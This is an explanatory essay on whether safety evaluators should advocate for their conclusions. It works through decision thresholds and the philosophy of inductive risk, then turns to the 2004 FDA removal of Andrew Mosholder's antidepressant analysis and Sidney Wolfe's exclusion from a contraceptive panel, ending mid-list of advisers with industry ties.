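# Should safety evaluators advocate for their conclusions or keep their findings neutral?

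## How a finding becomes a recommendation and a decision

Governments and companies rely on evaluators to help them decide whether a drug or an AI system is safe enough to release. These evaluators may be staff reviewers at a drug agency, outside experts or organisations that test AI models. An evaluator examines the evidence and reports to a decision forum, which is the meeting, committee or management body that hears the evidence and then decides or advises. Evaluators often reach a conclusion before the forum meets, and people disagree about what should happen next. The evaluator might argue for the conclusion or present only the measurements. The forum might also go ahead without the evaluator, as happened in 2004 when the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept its analyst Andrew Mosholder from presenting his conclusion about antidepressants to an advisory committee.

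People in such disputes tend to confuse the questions of who may take part, what participants may say and who decides. They also use phrases such as "the evidence shows that the drug is dangerous", which can express a measurement, a judgement about it or a call for action. An example with numbers helps to distinguish these.

### One trial, four steps

In a hypothetical trial, 2,000 patients take a drug and 2,000 take a placebo. Twelve patients on the drug and five on the placebo suffer a serious harm. The rates are 0.6% and 0.25%, a difference of 3.5 patients per 1,000. The **finding** is this difference together with its uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5 fewer harmed patients per 1,000 on the drug to 7.5 more. If the drug did not affect the risk of this harm, chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about one time in seven.

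A **conclusion** is a judgement of what the finding shows, and it depends on prior knowledge as well as the trial. Suppose, for simplicity, that the drug either doubles the risk or has no effect. A split of 12 to 5 is about four times as probable if the drug doubles the risk as if it has no effect (this number is called the likelihood ratio). An analyst who knew similar drugs and gave this one a 10% chance of doubling the risk before the trial should now put the probability at about 30%. An analyst who started at 50% should now be at about 80%. These two disagree about the facts, and a larger trial would bring them closer together.

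A **recommendation** is a statement of what someone should do, such as "put a warning on the label". It depends on the conclusion and on how bad each possible mistake would be. The **decision** belongs to whoever has the authority to order the warning, who may have to consider matters the analyst never studied, such as the law or the drugs patients would take instead.

An analyst can advocate, meaning argue so that others will adopt their view, at either of the middle steps. For example, they can argue hard that the drug probably raises the risk without taking a position on the label.

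### When to act on a probability

The step from conclusion to recommendation has a simple formula. Let p be the probability that the drug causes the harm, C1 the cost of a needless warning (patients avoid a drug that would have helped them) and C2 the cost of a missed harm. Warning is a mistake only if the drug is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. Staying silent is a mistake only if the drug is harmful, so its expected cost is p × C2. Warning is the cheaper course when p × C2 is greater than (1 − p) × C1, which rearranges to:

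p > C1 / (C1 + C2)

Two analysts might both put the probability at 0.3, but one thinks a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless warning, while the other thinks the two mistakes are equally bad.

| C1 | C2 | Threshold | Expected cost of warning | Expected cost of silence | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 2.7 | Warn |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | Do not warn |

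They recommend opposite things, and neither is wrong about the trial. New data would end their disagreement only if it moved the probability below 0.1 or above 0.5, where both would give the same advice.

The formula is familiar in medicine, where *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) uses this kind of reasoning to work out when a doctor should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. It includes the option of running another test first, which gives two thresholds, one between doing nothing and testing and another between testing and treating. A drug agency has the same option when it can order another study. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) gives the basic treatment threshold as 1/(1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who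 does not. With B at 9 and H at 1, this again comes to 0.1. The paper then adds a multiplier for the patient's own values, so that someone who minds the harms of treatment twice as much has a threshold twice as high. The correct threshold for a given drug therefore varies with who bears the consequences.

### Can the evaluator stop at the probability?

The formula suggests that the evaluator can supply p and the forum can supply the costs. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether this division can work. The view that it can, and should, rests on the "value-free ideal". Dressel's *Inductive risk* states this ideal as a norm that scientists should do what they can to keep significant "non-epistemic" value judgements (moral, social or political ones) out of properly scientific choices.

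*The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (Rudner, 1953) gives the best-known argument that scientists make value judgments as part of doing science. Scientists accept and reject hypotheses, but evidence never fully verifies a hypothesis, so a scientist who accepts one has decided that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how serious a mistake would be. We would want more confidence before accepting that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than before accepting that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Carl Hempel later named the chance of error in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

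Rudner argued that researchers make the value judgement when they choose a significance level, the rate of false alarms they will tolerate. Given the same 17 patients in the invented trial, a researcher who uses the customary 5% level would report no significant effect, while one who tolerates 15% would report that the drug causes harm.

Rudner argued that researchers cannot avoid value judgements by reporting only the strength of the evidence and leaving others to decide whether to accept the hypothesis. He reasoned that settling on a probability p means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is p, which also requires a value judgement.

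Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, defended the reply with the example of a batch of polio vaccine that has passed a test for live virus. The hypothesis that the batch is safe does not specify whether the vaccine is meant for children or for pet monkeys, and the evidence might be good enough for monkeys but not for children. If the scientist accepts or rejects the hypothesis once and for all, the physician or the veterinarian gets the wrong answer. Adopting the strictest standard does not help, since it is too strict for uses with lower stakes. The scientist should therefore give both of them the same probability that the batch is safe and let each decide, or make a separate judgement for each use.

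Jeffrey answered Rudner's regress by saying that scientists should no more accept hypotheses about probabilities than any other hypotheses. But he conceded that the difficulties with his account "may be fatal". It needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence confers probability, and it would be hard to put into practice. It also did not resemble ordinary science, whose textbooks print Maxwell's equations without giving their degree of confirmation.

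The vaccine example's relevance to a safety evaluator depends on who will read the report. A committee voting on one warning label is a single user with a known choice, and Jeffrey conceded that in industrial quality control the context usually makes the intended action clear. But doctors and patients usually act on a drug report too. They have different harms to weigh, so a simple "safe" or "unsafe" will suit some of them badly.

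### Judgements made before the probability exists

Douglas (2000), in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, made a more damaging objection to Jeffrey. She argued that scientists take inductive risks long before anyone accepts or rejects the final hypothesis, and that a decision-maker who is given a probability can't see those risks.

Her main example is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They dosed rats for two years, then examined slides of their livers for tumours. Robert Squire re-read the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency. In 1990 a team of seven pathologists, working for a contractor at the request of the paper industry, read them a third time. The three readings produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists could not readily agree even with a newly revised classification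 system, so they voted, and counted four out of seven as a consensus. Their reading led Maine to relax its dioxin regulation.

A pathologist who calls every borderline growth harmless will miss some cancers, and regulation will tend to be too weak, while calling them all cancers will raise some false alarms, and industry will pay for unnecessary rules. Hiding which slides come from dosed animals normally removes much of the problem by spreading errors evenly across dosed and undosed animals, but it could not do so here because the livers showed visible signs of poisoning at the two higher doses. The pathologists could tell which slides came from heavily dosed rats, and most of the borderline cases were among those slides.

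Scientists face the same difficulty when they interpret the counts. The study used 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so seeing no effect at the lowest dose may mean that the dose is safe or that the study was too small. Countries that assumed a safe threshold set acceptable dioxin levels about 100 times higher than countries that assumed no threshold, such as the United States.

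Douglas gave values only an indirect role at these points. Researchers may use them to decide how much risk of error to tolerate, but never as evidence that a claim is true. Wanting a drug to be safe, for example, is no reason to believe that it is. She saw no need for moral or social values where the chance of error is tiny or where an error would have no effect outside the research itself.

### Does Jeffrey's reply survive?

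Suppose that five of the 17 harms in the invented trial are borderline cases, four on the drug and one on the placebo. If all five are counted, the split is 12 to 5, and the analyst who started at 10% arrives at a probability of about 0.32. If none are counted, the split is 8 to 4 and the probability is about 0.18. A forum with a threshold of 0.1 would warn in both cases, and one with a threshold of 0.5 would warn in neither. But a forum that thinks a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless warning has a threshold of 0.2, so its decision depends on whether the analyst counts the borderline cases, and its members won't know this if the report gives only one probability.

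So the simple version of Jeffrey's reply fails. An obvious repair is to report both numbers, and *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) proposes roughly this. Betz argues that advisers can avoid the plain statements, such as "dioxins are carcinogenic", that critics assume they must make. They can give ranges, run the analysis under several models and significance levels, or attach conditions ("if we count the borderline cases, then..."). A scientist who puts an assumption in an "if" clause no longer asserts it. Betz's example is the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, gives to its authors. It distinguishes six states of knowledge, from a process that is poorly understood to a variable with a full probability distribution, and sets the form of statement to use for each.

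In a later book that Betz quotes, Douglas answers that deciding an estimate of uncertainty is accurate enough is itself a judgement about which errors matter. Betz replies that advisers can keep weakening a claim until it is as secure as "plutonium is toxic" and the remaining doubt has no practical importance.

He is probably right that this is always possible, but it can leave a finding with little information. "The drug may raise the risk" was beyond dispute before anyone ran the trial. A forum needs a range narrow enough to fall mostly on one side of its threshold, and someone has to decide how far to narrow it. Other philosophers have raised related objections to Betz and Jeffrey. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, a direct reply to Betz, argues that the panel still has to "translate" scientific claims for its readers and so does not escape the problem.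 Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, revives Rudner's conclusion for science advisers in particular, partly by examining the form in which they have to communicate their results. Betz grants that scientists may lack the time or resources to find every uncertainty, but he takes this as a reason to try harder.

The repair works well when the contested choices are few enough for the analyst to list, such as five borderline patients in a footnote. It works less well when hundreds of slides each need a small judgement, because the evaluator can only say which way the close calls went and let someone else re-read a sample.

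There is still a good democratic reason to pursue the value-free ideal. Betz argues that elected institutions, rather than a handful of experts, should set collective goals. *Du Bois' democratic defence of the value free ideal* describes a related argument by the sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois, who held that the ideal protects public trust in science and lets the people best placed to use scientific information do so.

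Hidden caution also causes the same concern to be counted twice. Imagine an analyst who privately thinks the probability of harm is 0.08 but, because the patients are children, counts every doubtful case as a harm and reports 0.15. A committee with a threshold of 0.1 then issues a warning, though by its own values 0.08 does not justify one. The committee set a low threshold because harm to children is grave, and the analyst raised the probability for the same reason. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn of a comparable mistake in clinical models, where the same outcome can enter both the probability and the utilities.

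### Holding a view, stating it and campaigning for it

An evaluator who reports every assumption must still choose how to behave in front of the forum. The most widely used vocabulary for this choice comes from *The Honest Broker* (2007), by the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. He introduces it in the opening chapter, *Four idealized roles of science in policy and politics*, with the example of a visitor who asks a local where to eat. Pielke's later essay on the framework describes the four roles, which apply to the invented trial as follows.

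- The **pure scientist** publishes the trial and has no dealings with the committee.
- The **science arbiter** answers the committee's factual questions, such as how many extra patients per 1,000 come to harm.
- The **issue advocate** tries to narrow the committee's choice, usually to one option: "put a warning on the label".
- The **honest broker of policy alternatives** sets out the options, perhaps a warning, a restriction by age, a new study or no change, with the likely consequences of each.

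Pielke (2007), in *Making sense of science in policy and politics*, calls advocacy a noble role in any democracy. He objects to the "stealth issue advocate", who argues for an outcome while claiming only to report the science. He also thinks that one person can rarely act as arbiter or broker on a contested issue, because individuals have biases and gaps in their knowledge, and that committees do both jobs better. A broker may be unnecessary when the advocates taking part cover all the options between them. That condition may not hold in a drug hearing, where the manufacturer always has someone to speak for the product but there may be nobody to argue against it.

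4S's *From Honest Brokers to Thoughtful Partisans?* prefers the political scientist Charles Lindblom's "thoughtful partisan" to the broker. A thoughtful partisan is an analyst who admits that all analysis serves some interests over others and still tries to help solve a common problem instead of narrowing the public's choice.

Pielke's roles describe conduct, so an evaluator can have an opinion and keep it out of the work. *Devaluing Science*, a review of Pielke's book in The New Atlantis, describes the honest broker as having no stake or "stated interest" in the outcome, but an analyst can have an interest without stating it. Neutrality in this sense means reporting evidence without favouring an outcome. It does not require having no opinion, which would be unlikely for someone who has studied a drug for months.

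Holding an opinion, stating it and campaigning for it carry different risks. An analyst who thinks the drug needs a warning may lean that way when classifying borderline cases, even without voicing the opinion. If the analyst tells the committee, "I would warn, because I think a missed harm is nine times as bad as a needless warning", members who weigh the two mistakes equally can use the probability and disregard the advice. An analyst who campaigns selects the most persuasive results, lobbies members before the vote or takes the case to the press, which gives listeners reason to wonder what was left out.

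A forum that forbids its evaluators to state a view can keep them from campaigning for it, but they still hold the view, and it can still affect which cases they count and which results they show. The forum's members also lose the chance to ask them about it.

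## The FDA analyst kept from presenting his conclusion on antidepressants

In January 2004 the FDA took Andrew Mosholder's main talk off the agenda of an advisory committee that was to meet four weeks later. Mosholder had found that children who took antidepressants in clinical trials had suicidal thoughts or behaviour almost twice as often as children who took a placebo. The fullest account is the sworn testimony in the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *FDA's Role in Protecting the Public Health* (2005), the record of a September 2004 hearing. Russell Katz, the official who told Mosholder that someone else would speak, could not attend the hearing, so his reasons are known mainly from what other people say he told them.

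### The request and the analysis

Mosholder is a child psychiatrist who spent ten years reviewing drugs in the FDA division that Katz directed. While checking trials of Paxil in children, he noticed that the manufacturer, GlaxoSmithKline, had classified some suicidal events as "emotional lability". The FDA asked the company to look again, and in May 2003 its new analysis showed more suicidal thoughts and behaviour on Paxil than on placebo. By then Mosholder had moved to the Office of Drug Safety, which monitors drugs already on the market. In June Katz asked for him by name to advise on how to interpret the Paxil results and how to check the other antidepressants.

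Most of these drugs were selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs). The FDA had approved only fluoxetine (Prozac) for treating depression in children, but doctors could prescribe the others "off-label", meaning for a use the agency had not approved.

In July the FDA asked the makers of eight other antidepressants to copy GlaxoSmithKline's method by searching their trial records for strings of text such as "overdose", "suic", "hung" and "cut", then deciding, without knowing which children had taken the drug, which events might be suicidal. Some of the events this found were trivial, so for his main result Mosholder counted only those that met the regulatory definition of "serious", which here mostly meant that they threatened the child's life or led to a hospital stay. When he combined the trials, serious suicidal events were 1.9 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo, a statistically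 significant difference. No child in the trials died by suicide.

California Healthline's *FDA Official Admits Agency Withheld Report on Antidepressants and Suicide in Children*, a digest of press reports from April 2004, describes data from 22 studies of seven drugs in 4,250 children. Effexor and Paxil almost tripled the risk, Zoloft more than doubled it, and Prozac raised it least. Mosholder warned the House committee that the numbers for any single drug were much smaller and deserved less confidence than the combined figure.

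His written report, dated 18 February 2004, recommended that the FDA discourage off-label use of antidepressants in children. At the time, fluoxetine seemed to carry the least risk and was the only drug with proven benefit for childhood depression. He wanted interim measures because further analysis would take months and many children would use the drugs in the meantime. The British regulator had already advised against every SSRI except fluoxetine for depressed under-18s in December 2003. That decision gave his conclusion little independent support because, according to Robert Temple, the FDA's associate director for medical policy, the British had used the same data.

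### The reasons officials gave

At an internal briefing on 16 September 2003, colleagues questioned whether the events were suicidal acts or self-injury without intent to die. The next day, Katz called Mosholder's presentation "superb". But when Mosholder's supervisor, Mary Willy, proposed on 2 October that he present the Paxil findings to a paediatric committee, Katz replied that showing partial data in public had "great potential to be misleading and uninformative". Katz's division also began arranging for outside experts at Columbia University to reclassify the events.

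Even so, the division kept Mosholder on the programme for the February meeting, and a draft agenda in December gave him 45 minutes. On 18 December he showed the planning group an outline that included the 1.9 figure. Katz telephoned him on 6 January.

Mosholder gave one of the two accounts of that call under oath. Senator Charles Grassley, whose staff had interviewed FDA employees, gave the other in a letter in the Senate Committee on Finance's *Grassley questions FDA about information on antidepressants, suicide* (2004). Officials offered more reasons after the press reported the story.

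| Date | Speaker | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2004 | Katz, as Mosholder recalled it | Mosholder's view of the data differed from the division's |
| 6 January 2004 | Katz, as Grassley reported it | Mosholder had reached a different conclusion and used incomplete data |
| Early April 2004 | An unnamed senior FDA official, to the press | The results were not final |
| 14 April 2004 | The FDA, in a letter to the House committee | The data had limitations, and his conclusion might look like the agency's and lead patients to stop drugs that were helping them |
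| 15 April 2004 | Temple, in a newspaper interview | The data were "not ripe", and discouraging treatment too much could cost lives |
| 23 September 2004 | Temple, in testimony | Experts needed to review the events before anyone drew a conclusion from them |

None of these officials said that reaching a conclusion was enough to disqualify Mosholder. Katz reportedly objected that Mosholder's conclusion differed from that of Katz's division, which thought the data could not yet answer the question. The division's staff presented that view in February.

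The FDA also let outsiders with a known conclusion take part. According to the transcript of the February meeting, FDA's *Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee with the Pediatric Subcommittee*, the committee member Andrew Leon and the invited speaker David Shaffer had served on a professional task force on SSRIs and suicidal behaviour in young people. The task force had just reported, provisionally, that the evidence did not suggest the drugs raised the risk. The agency announced this at the start and both men stayed. This shows that the agency thought disclosure could deal with a prior conclusion, although neither man, unlike Mosholder, would have been mistaken for speaking for the FDA.

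The claim that the report was not final is weak. FDA employees repeatedly told Grassley's staff that reviewers regularly presented work to advisory committees before their superiors had cleared it.

The objection about classification was much stronger. The companies had interpreted the July request in different ways, and at least one had searched its records without hiding who took the drug. Some labelled almost everything they found a suicide attempt, including cases where a child swallowed a few pills in front of a parent. Other suicidal acts might have been recorded as accidents. In April FDA officials gave the example of a girl who had slapped her own face. Mosholder's main result did not include her, and Temple told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that he was embarrassed about having used a similar example. Restricting the count to serious events had removed many of the trivial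 cases, but it couldn't establish whether all the remaining ones were suicidal.

Misclassifying events can hide a real risk or create a false one. Suppose that 4% of children on a drug and 2% on placebo become suicidal, a ratio of 2. If trivial accidents are wrongly counted as suicidal and add two percentage points to each group, the rates become 6% and 4% and the ratio falls to 1.5. Mosholder noted in his report that random errors tend to hide a risk in this way. Temple worried about an error in the other direction. Suppose the drug has no effect on suicidal behaviour, so that the true rate is 2% in both groups, but makes some children agitated or hostile. If doctors describe that agitation in words that count as suicidal for another 2% of the children on the drug, the rates become 4% and 2%, a doubling that isn't real. Mosholder could not rule this out by re-reading the cases himself, because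 he knew which children had taken the drug, much as the pathologists in Douglas's dioxin example could tell which rats had received high doses.

Grassley, however, thought the turning point came when Mosholder added a recommendation. FDA employees told his staff that the Office of New Drugs, which included Katz's division, preferred safety reviews to remain "sterile" because a recommendation pressured the office to act.

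The dates only partly support him. Katz objected to a public presentation in October, before Mosholder had proposed discouraging the drugs, and the plan for the Columbia review dates from the same period. But despite these doubts, Mosholder kept his place on the agenda until he circulated his result. Grassley also reported that someone had told Mosholder he might be able to present if he changed his recommendations. Mosholder himself testified that a supervisor offered him alternative wording after the meeting, while he was finishing the March version of his report. He attributed his removal from the agenda to a lack of confidence in the data. The scientific doubts were probably sincere, though an unwelcome recommendation may have made them seem more pressing.

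### What the committee heard in February

Mosholder did speak on 2 February, in a talk listed on the agenda as "Office of Drug Safety Data Resources for the Study of Suicidal Events". He described the reports of side effects that doctors and patients send to the FDA once a drug is on sale, and concluded that clinical trials were a better source of evidence.

The new drugs office had wanted Mosholder to include "reporting rates", which divide the number of reports by the number of prescriptions. He and his colleagues in drug safety declined. Most harms go unreported, so the rates would have been very low whatever the drugs' effects, and depressed children may become suicidal without any drug. Grassley called the request an attempt to present misleading data. Mosholder, more mildly, told the House committee he understood that the office wanted the figures for completeness.

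His deputy director asked him to prepare brief remarks in case a committee member raised the trial analysis. Nobody did, even though the San Francisco Chronicle had reported the day before on the analysis and its removal from the agenda.

Thomas Laughren, a team leader in Katz's division, presented the trial data instead. He went through the results study by study and explained the division's reservations. Many of the studies showed more suicidal events on the drug. Katz told the committee that some FDA reviewers thought the data were already good enough to establish a link. Members therefore knew about the possible risk and the staff's disagreement over it.

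They did not see the combined figure or the separate count of serious events. The British Medical Journal later reported that Laughren said the FDA had withheld Mosholder's conclusions, not the data. This is only partly right, because a ratio of 1.9 across 22 trials is a finding, and it can't easily be worked out from a list of small studies with conflicting results. Mosholder testified that the risk would "perhaps" have been more obvious if he had given the talk.

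The committee was concerned anyway and, according to its minutes, advised the FDA to tell the public and health workers about possible harm to a minority of children. On 22 March the agency asked the makers of ten antidepressants to add a warning that doctors should watch patients of all ages for worsening depression or suicidal behaviour, especially at the start of treatment. The agency said it had not concluded that the drugs caused either problem.

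### The Columbia review and the second analysis

The Columbia project was designed to resolve doubts about how to interpret the events. The FDA asked the companies for more cases, including adverse events they had not counted as suicidal. It sent the descriptions to Columbia, where an international panel of specialists in child and adolescent suicide classified them without knowing which patients had taken a drug and which had taken a placebo.

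Tarek Hammad, a reviewer in Katz's division, then analysed the reclassified events. Mosholder had worked from company summaries, but Hammad had a record for each patient, so he could adjust for differences between the groups in a trial. By mid-July 2004 he had found that definite suicidal thoughts and behaviour were 1.8 times as frequent on the drugs as on placebo, and the difference was again statistically significant. The signal was a little stronger for some drugs and weaker for others than in Mosholder's analysis, but the overall ratio was close to his 1.9.

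Mosholder's recommendation held up less well than his conclusion. Soon afterwards Hammad obtained results from the Treatment for Adolescents with Depression Study, a fluoxetine trial funded by the National Institute of Mental Health. The drug relieved depression, but patients who took it also had more suicidal events, by a ratio that Mosholder recalled as between 4 and 5. He had steered patients towards fluoxetine partly because earlier trials of it had shown no such excess. His other reason, that it had the best evidence of benefit, still held.

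The committee met again with the FDA's Pediatric Advisory Committee on 13 and 14 September. The programme in FDA's *Joint Meeting of the CDER Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee* (2004) lists talks by Kelly Posner of Columbia on the classification, Hammad on his results and then Mosholder on how the two analyses compared. The FDA had put Mosholder's report on its website several weeks earlier.

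Members said the new work had increased their confidence in the result. They concluded that the risk applied to all the drugs studied, and wanted the warning to cover untested antidepressants too. They opposed a ban on use in children, because those who did not respond to fluoxetine would need an alternative. They voted 15 to 8 to recommend a boxed warning, which appears at the top of a drug's label. Temple told the House Committee on Energy and Commerce that the discussion had shown concern about frightening people away from treatment.

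The FDA ordered the boxed warning in October 2004. The warning cited 24 short trials with more than 4,400 young patients, in which about 4% of those on an antidepressant had suicidal thoughts or behaviour, compared with 2% on placebo. In 2007 the agency extended the warning to young adults up to age 24.

### What the delay bought and cost

The Columbia review took extra months, but it gave a good answer to the reasonable objection that agitation mistaken for suicidal behaviour could explain some or all of the doubling. After the review, this was much harder to believe. Temple said the agency had no idea in advance whether the review would strengthen or weaken the result. A further test is worth the delay when its result could change the decision, and here it could have. If the ratio had fallen to 1, discouraging treatment would have been a mistake.

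The second analysis closely matched the first, but the FDA may still have had good reason to order it. Even so, the agency could have shown its advisers Mosholder's analysis while postponing its own conclusion.

The harm from waiting is harder to measure. Taken at face value, the rates on the boxed warning mean two extra children with suicidal thoughts or behaviour for every 100 who take the drugs. Families who started treatment between February and October 2004 had no clear official statement of that risk, although the FDA had advised against Paxil for depressed children in June 2003 and had announced a possible excess of suicidal events on several other drugs in October 2003.

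The delay was more serious because the drugs' benefits were in doubt, and even a small risk is harder to justify for a drug that may do nothing. Companies had tested seven of these drugs against depression in children, and the FDA had found convincing evidence of benefit only for fluoxetine. Temple replied that about half of all adult trials fail even for antidepressants that work, so a failed trial in children is weak evidence that a drug is useless. He did not claim that the other drugs had been shown to help.

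### Did the warning itself do harm?

Temple feared that a warning could cause deaths by discouraging treatment, and researchers have argued ever since about whether he was right. If the boxed warning did more harm than good, delaying it was beneficial.

*Early Evidence on the Effects of Regulators' Suicidality Warnings on SSRI Prescriptions and Suicide in Children and Adolescents* (Gibbons et al., 2007) gave the fear its first strong support. SSRI prescriptions to young people in the United States fell by about 22% after the warnings, and the youth suicide rate rose by 14% between 2003 and 2004. Critics pointed out that the timing was wrong, because most of 2004 had passed before the FDA ordered the boxed warning, and the large drop in prescriptions came in 2005, when suicides did not continue to rise.

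A larger study, *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior after FDA warnings and media coverage* (Lu et al., 2014), used records from 11 US health plans to compare what happened after the warnings with what earlier trends predicted. Two years later, antidepressant use among adolescents was about 31% lower than expected, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were about 22% higher. Suicide deaths did not change detectably. The study used the poisonings as a proxy for suicide attempts. Other researchers disputed this because many attempts involve other methods and some of these poisonings are accidents.

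England provides some of the best evidence on the other side. SSRI prescribing to under-18s fell sharply there after the British regulator acted in 2003. Wheeler, Gunnell and colleagues (BMJ, 2008) found no rise in suicides or in hospital admissions for self-harm. Suicide is rare in this age group, so their study could have missed a small effect, but it should have detected a large one.

In the most recent major review, *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (2024), Soumerai and colleagues included only the 11 studies whose designs they considered strong enough. These studies found fewer visits for depression, fewer diagnoses and less treatment after the warnings, along with more poisonings and suicide deaths. Soumerai and colleagues called on the FDA to consider replacing the boxed warning with an ordinary one. The studies compared whole populations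 before and after the warnings, so other changes in the same years could account for part of the pattern.

The boxed warning was still on the labels in 2025, when political pressure in the United States favored more scrutiny of prescribing these drugs to children. An executive order that February directed a presidential commission to assess the "threat" from prescribing SSRIs and several other kinds of drugs to children.

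The evidence that the warnings reduced treatment is strong, while the evidence that they raised suicides is weaker and still contested. Temple's concern was therefore reasonable, but it applied equally to the warning the FDA issued after all its checks. Classifying events carefully makes a warning more accurate, and an accurate warning can still frighten people away from treatment they need. That risk is a poor reason to keep a finding from a committee of experts, though it does justify taking care over what to recommend and how to word it.

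### Could the committee have heard both views?

At the hearing, the chairman, Joe Barton, asked Temple why the FDA had kept Mosholder from presenting instead of trusting the committee to find any flaws in his analysis. Temple answered, "We could probably have done that and offered our own critique". He said the agency had feared that the public would mistake the analysis for an FDA conclusion.

Such a session would have been easy to arrange. Mosholder could have presented the combined ratio and his conclusion, with "draft" and "the view of one reviewer" on every slide. Laughren could then have explained the problems in the company data and the plan for the Columbia review. The FDA could have ended by saying that it had not reached a conclusion and that nobody should stop taking an antidepressant without talking to a doctor.

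Labeling the report a draft would have answered the complaint that it was not final. Committee members would also have found the doubts about classification easier to follow if they had seen the result those doubts concerned. Temple objected that the committee could not review every case itself, which would have taken months, but it didn't need to. Its members included psychiatrists and biostatisticians, who could have understood that the answer depended on how experts classified the cases and said whether they wanted to wait.

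Mosholder could also have left out his recommendation. The FDA had announced on 12 January that the committee would not consider options for definitive regulatory action until a second meeting in the summer. Presenting only his conclusion would have fitted that plan and kept his advice on off-label prescribing separate from the question of whether the drugs raised the risk.

The fear of being misread is the hardest to answer. Reporters may drop a label, and even an accurate headline such as "FDA analyst finds double the risk" would have alarmed many parents. But removing the talk did not prevent this. The Chronicle published the story anyway, with the added news that the agency had taken the analyst off the agenda.

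In September the FDA let both reviewers speak and the meeting went smoothly, but the two agreed by then, so it didn't test how the public would handle an open dispute. It is also unclear whether letting Mosholder present his conclusion in February would have changed what happened next. "I guess we will never know," he told the hearing. Temple recalled that members had doubted whether data collected in this way could be useful at all, so they might have heard Mosholder out and still asked for the Columbia results. They might also have pressed for an immediate statement about children.

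## Advisers removed from US drug and vaccine committees

Sidney Wolfe, unlike Mosholder, was a voting member of an FDA advisory committee. In December 2011 the FDA barred him from voting on the safety of two contraceptives because his newsletter had told readers not to take them. In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. In both cases officials said they were protecting the committee from bias, but the FDA objected to an opinion Wolfe had published, while Kennedy mainly alleged financial conflicts of interest.

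### Wolfe and the contraceptives panel

Wolfe, a doctor, ran the health research group at Public Citizen, a consumer advocacy organisation. He had served for more than three and a half years on the FDA's Drug Safety and Risk Management Advisory Committee. On 8 December 2011 it was to meet jointly with the committee on reproductive health drugs to discuss Yaz, Yasmin and other contraceptive pills containing the hormone drospirenone.

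The agency wanted advice on whether these pills caused more blood clots than other pills. Before the meeting, the FDA (2011) described six published studies with conflicting results and a study of its own that suggested a risk about 1.5 times as high. The members eventually discussed ten studies. *FDA Advisors on Yaz and Yasmin Have Industry Ties* (2012), a letter from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), reported that the three studies funded by the manufacturer, Bayer, found no extra risk, while the other seven, taken together, did.

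The FDA telephoned Wolfe less than 48 hours before the meeting. He recalled in *Removal of Consumer Advocate From December 8 Advisory Committee Meeting* that the caller told him he had an "intellectual conflict of interest" and that Janet Woodcock, the head of the FDA's drug centre, had agreed to his removal. Wolfe's newsletter classed both pills as "do not use", at first because they can raise blood potassium to dangerous levels and later because of the clots.

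The rule behind this was probably the agency's "appearance" test. Warner (2012), who oversaw the advisory committees, explained that a financial conflict keeps a member out unless the FDA grants a waiver. The agency can also exclude a member if a reasonable person who knew the facts would question their impartiality. This wording comes from a federal regulation on personal and business relationships, and it gives officials a lot of discretion when they apply it to an opinion.

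The FDA first offered Wolfe time to speak in the public session. He declined because he could not question anyone or vote. When he protested, the agency offered him a seat with the right to speak but no vote, the same terms it gives the drug industry's representative. He declined that offer too.

Wolfe did not vote, but sources differ on whether he served as a non-voting member. Pink Sheet's *FDA Intellectual Bias Policy Takes Wolfe Off Contraceptives Safety Review* reported that he had not accepted the compromise, while *FDA Responds to Conflict of Interest Uproar* (Gaffney, 2012) reported that he eventually served as a non-voting member. Wolfe issued his statement two days before the meeting, so he could have changed his mind.

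### Does being informed make someone biased?

Wolfe replied that the rule would exclude people for knowing too much. Other members had almost certainly read the same studies and decided whether to keep prescribing the pills. If an informed opinion were a conflict of interest, the FDA would have to remove many of its best-qualified advisers. He also predicted that experts would become reluctant to serve, and that interested parties would use the rule to remove scientists whose views they disliked.

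Wolfe did accept some limits and had stepped aside from four earlier meetings because Public Citizen had petitions pending at the FDA to ban the drugs under discussion. He thought a petitioner, as a party to the case, should not also vote on it.

A defender of the FDA could say that the newsletter put him in much the same position. "Do not use" is a recommendation in the sense used earlier, and he had published it to persuade people. If he had voted that the pills' benefits outweighed their risks, he would have publicly contradicted his own advice, while a doctor can stop prescribing a pill without anyone noticing. But a doctor who has given the pill to hundreds of patients also has a reason to resist finding that it was dangerous. The two conflicts differ in degree, and it is hard to see why that difference should bar him from voting but not the doctor.

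### The vote, and who cast it

The FDA asked whether the benefits of these pills for preventing pregnancy outweighed their risks for women who want contraception. Fifteen members voted yes and eleven voted no. They then voted 21 to 5 that the current labels did not adequately describe the risks and benefits.

A month later Washington Monthly reported, from an investigation with the British medical journal BMJ, that at least four voting members had worked for or received research money from companies that made or licensed the pills. POGO gave the details and confirmed with the FDA that all four had voted yes:

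- Paula Hillard of Stanford had earned less than $10,000 as a Bayer consultant in 2010. In October of that year she attended a company meeting about drospirenone pills.
- Julia Johnson, the acting chair, had run four trials for Bayer or a company it acquired between 2005 and 2008. She said that she received no personal funding and that the hormonal product was a menopause treatment.
- Anne Burke of Johns Hopkins had disclosed research funding from Bayer in two journal articles in 2008.
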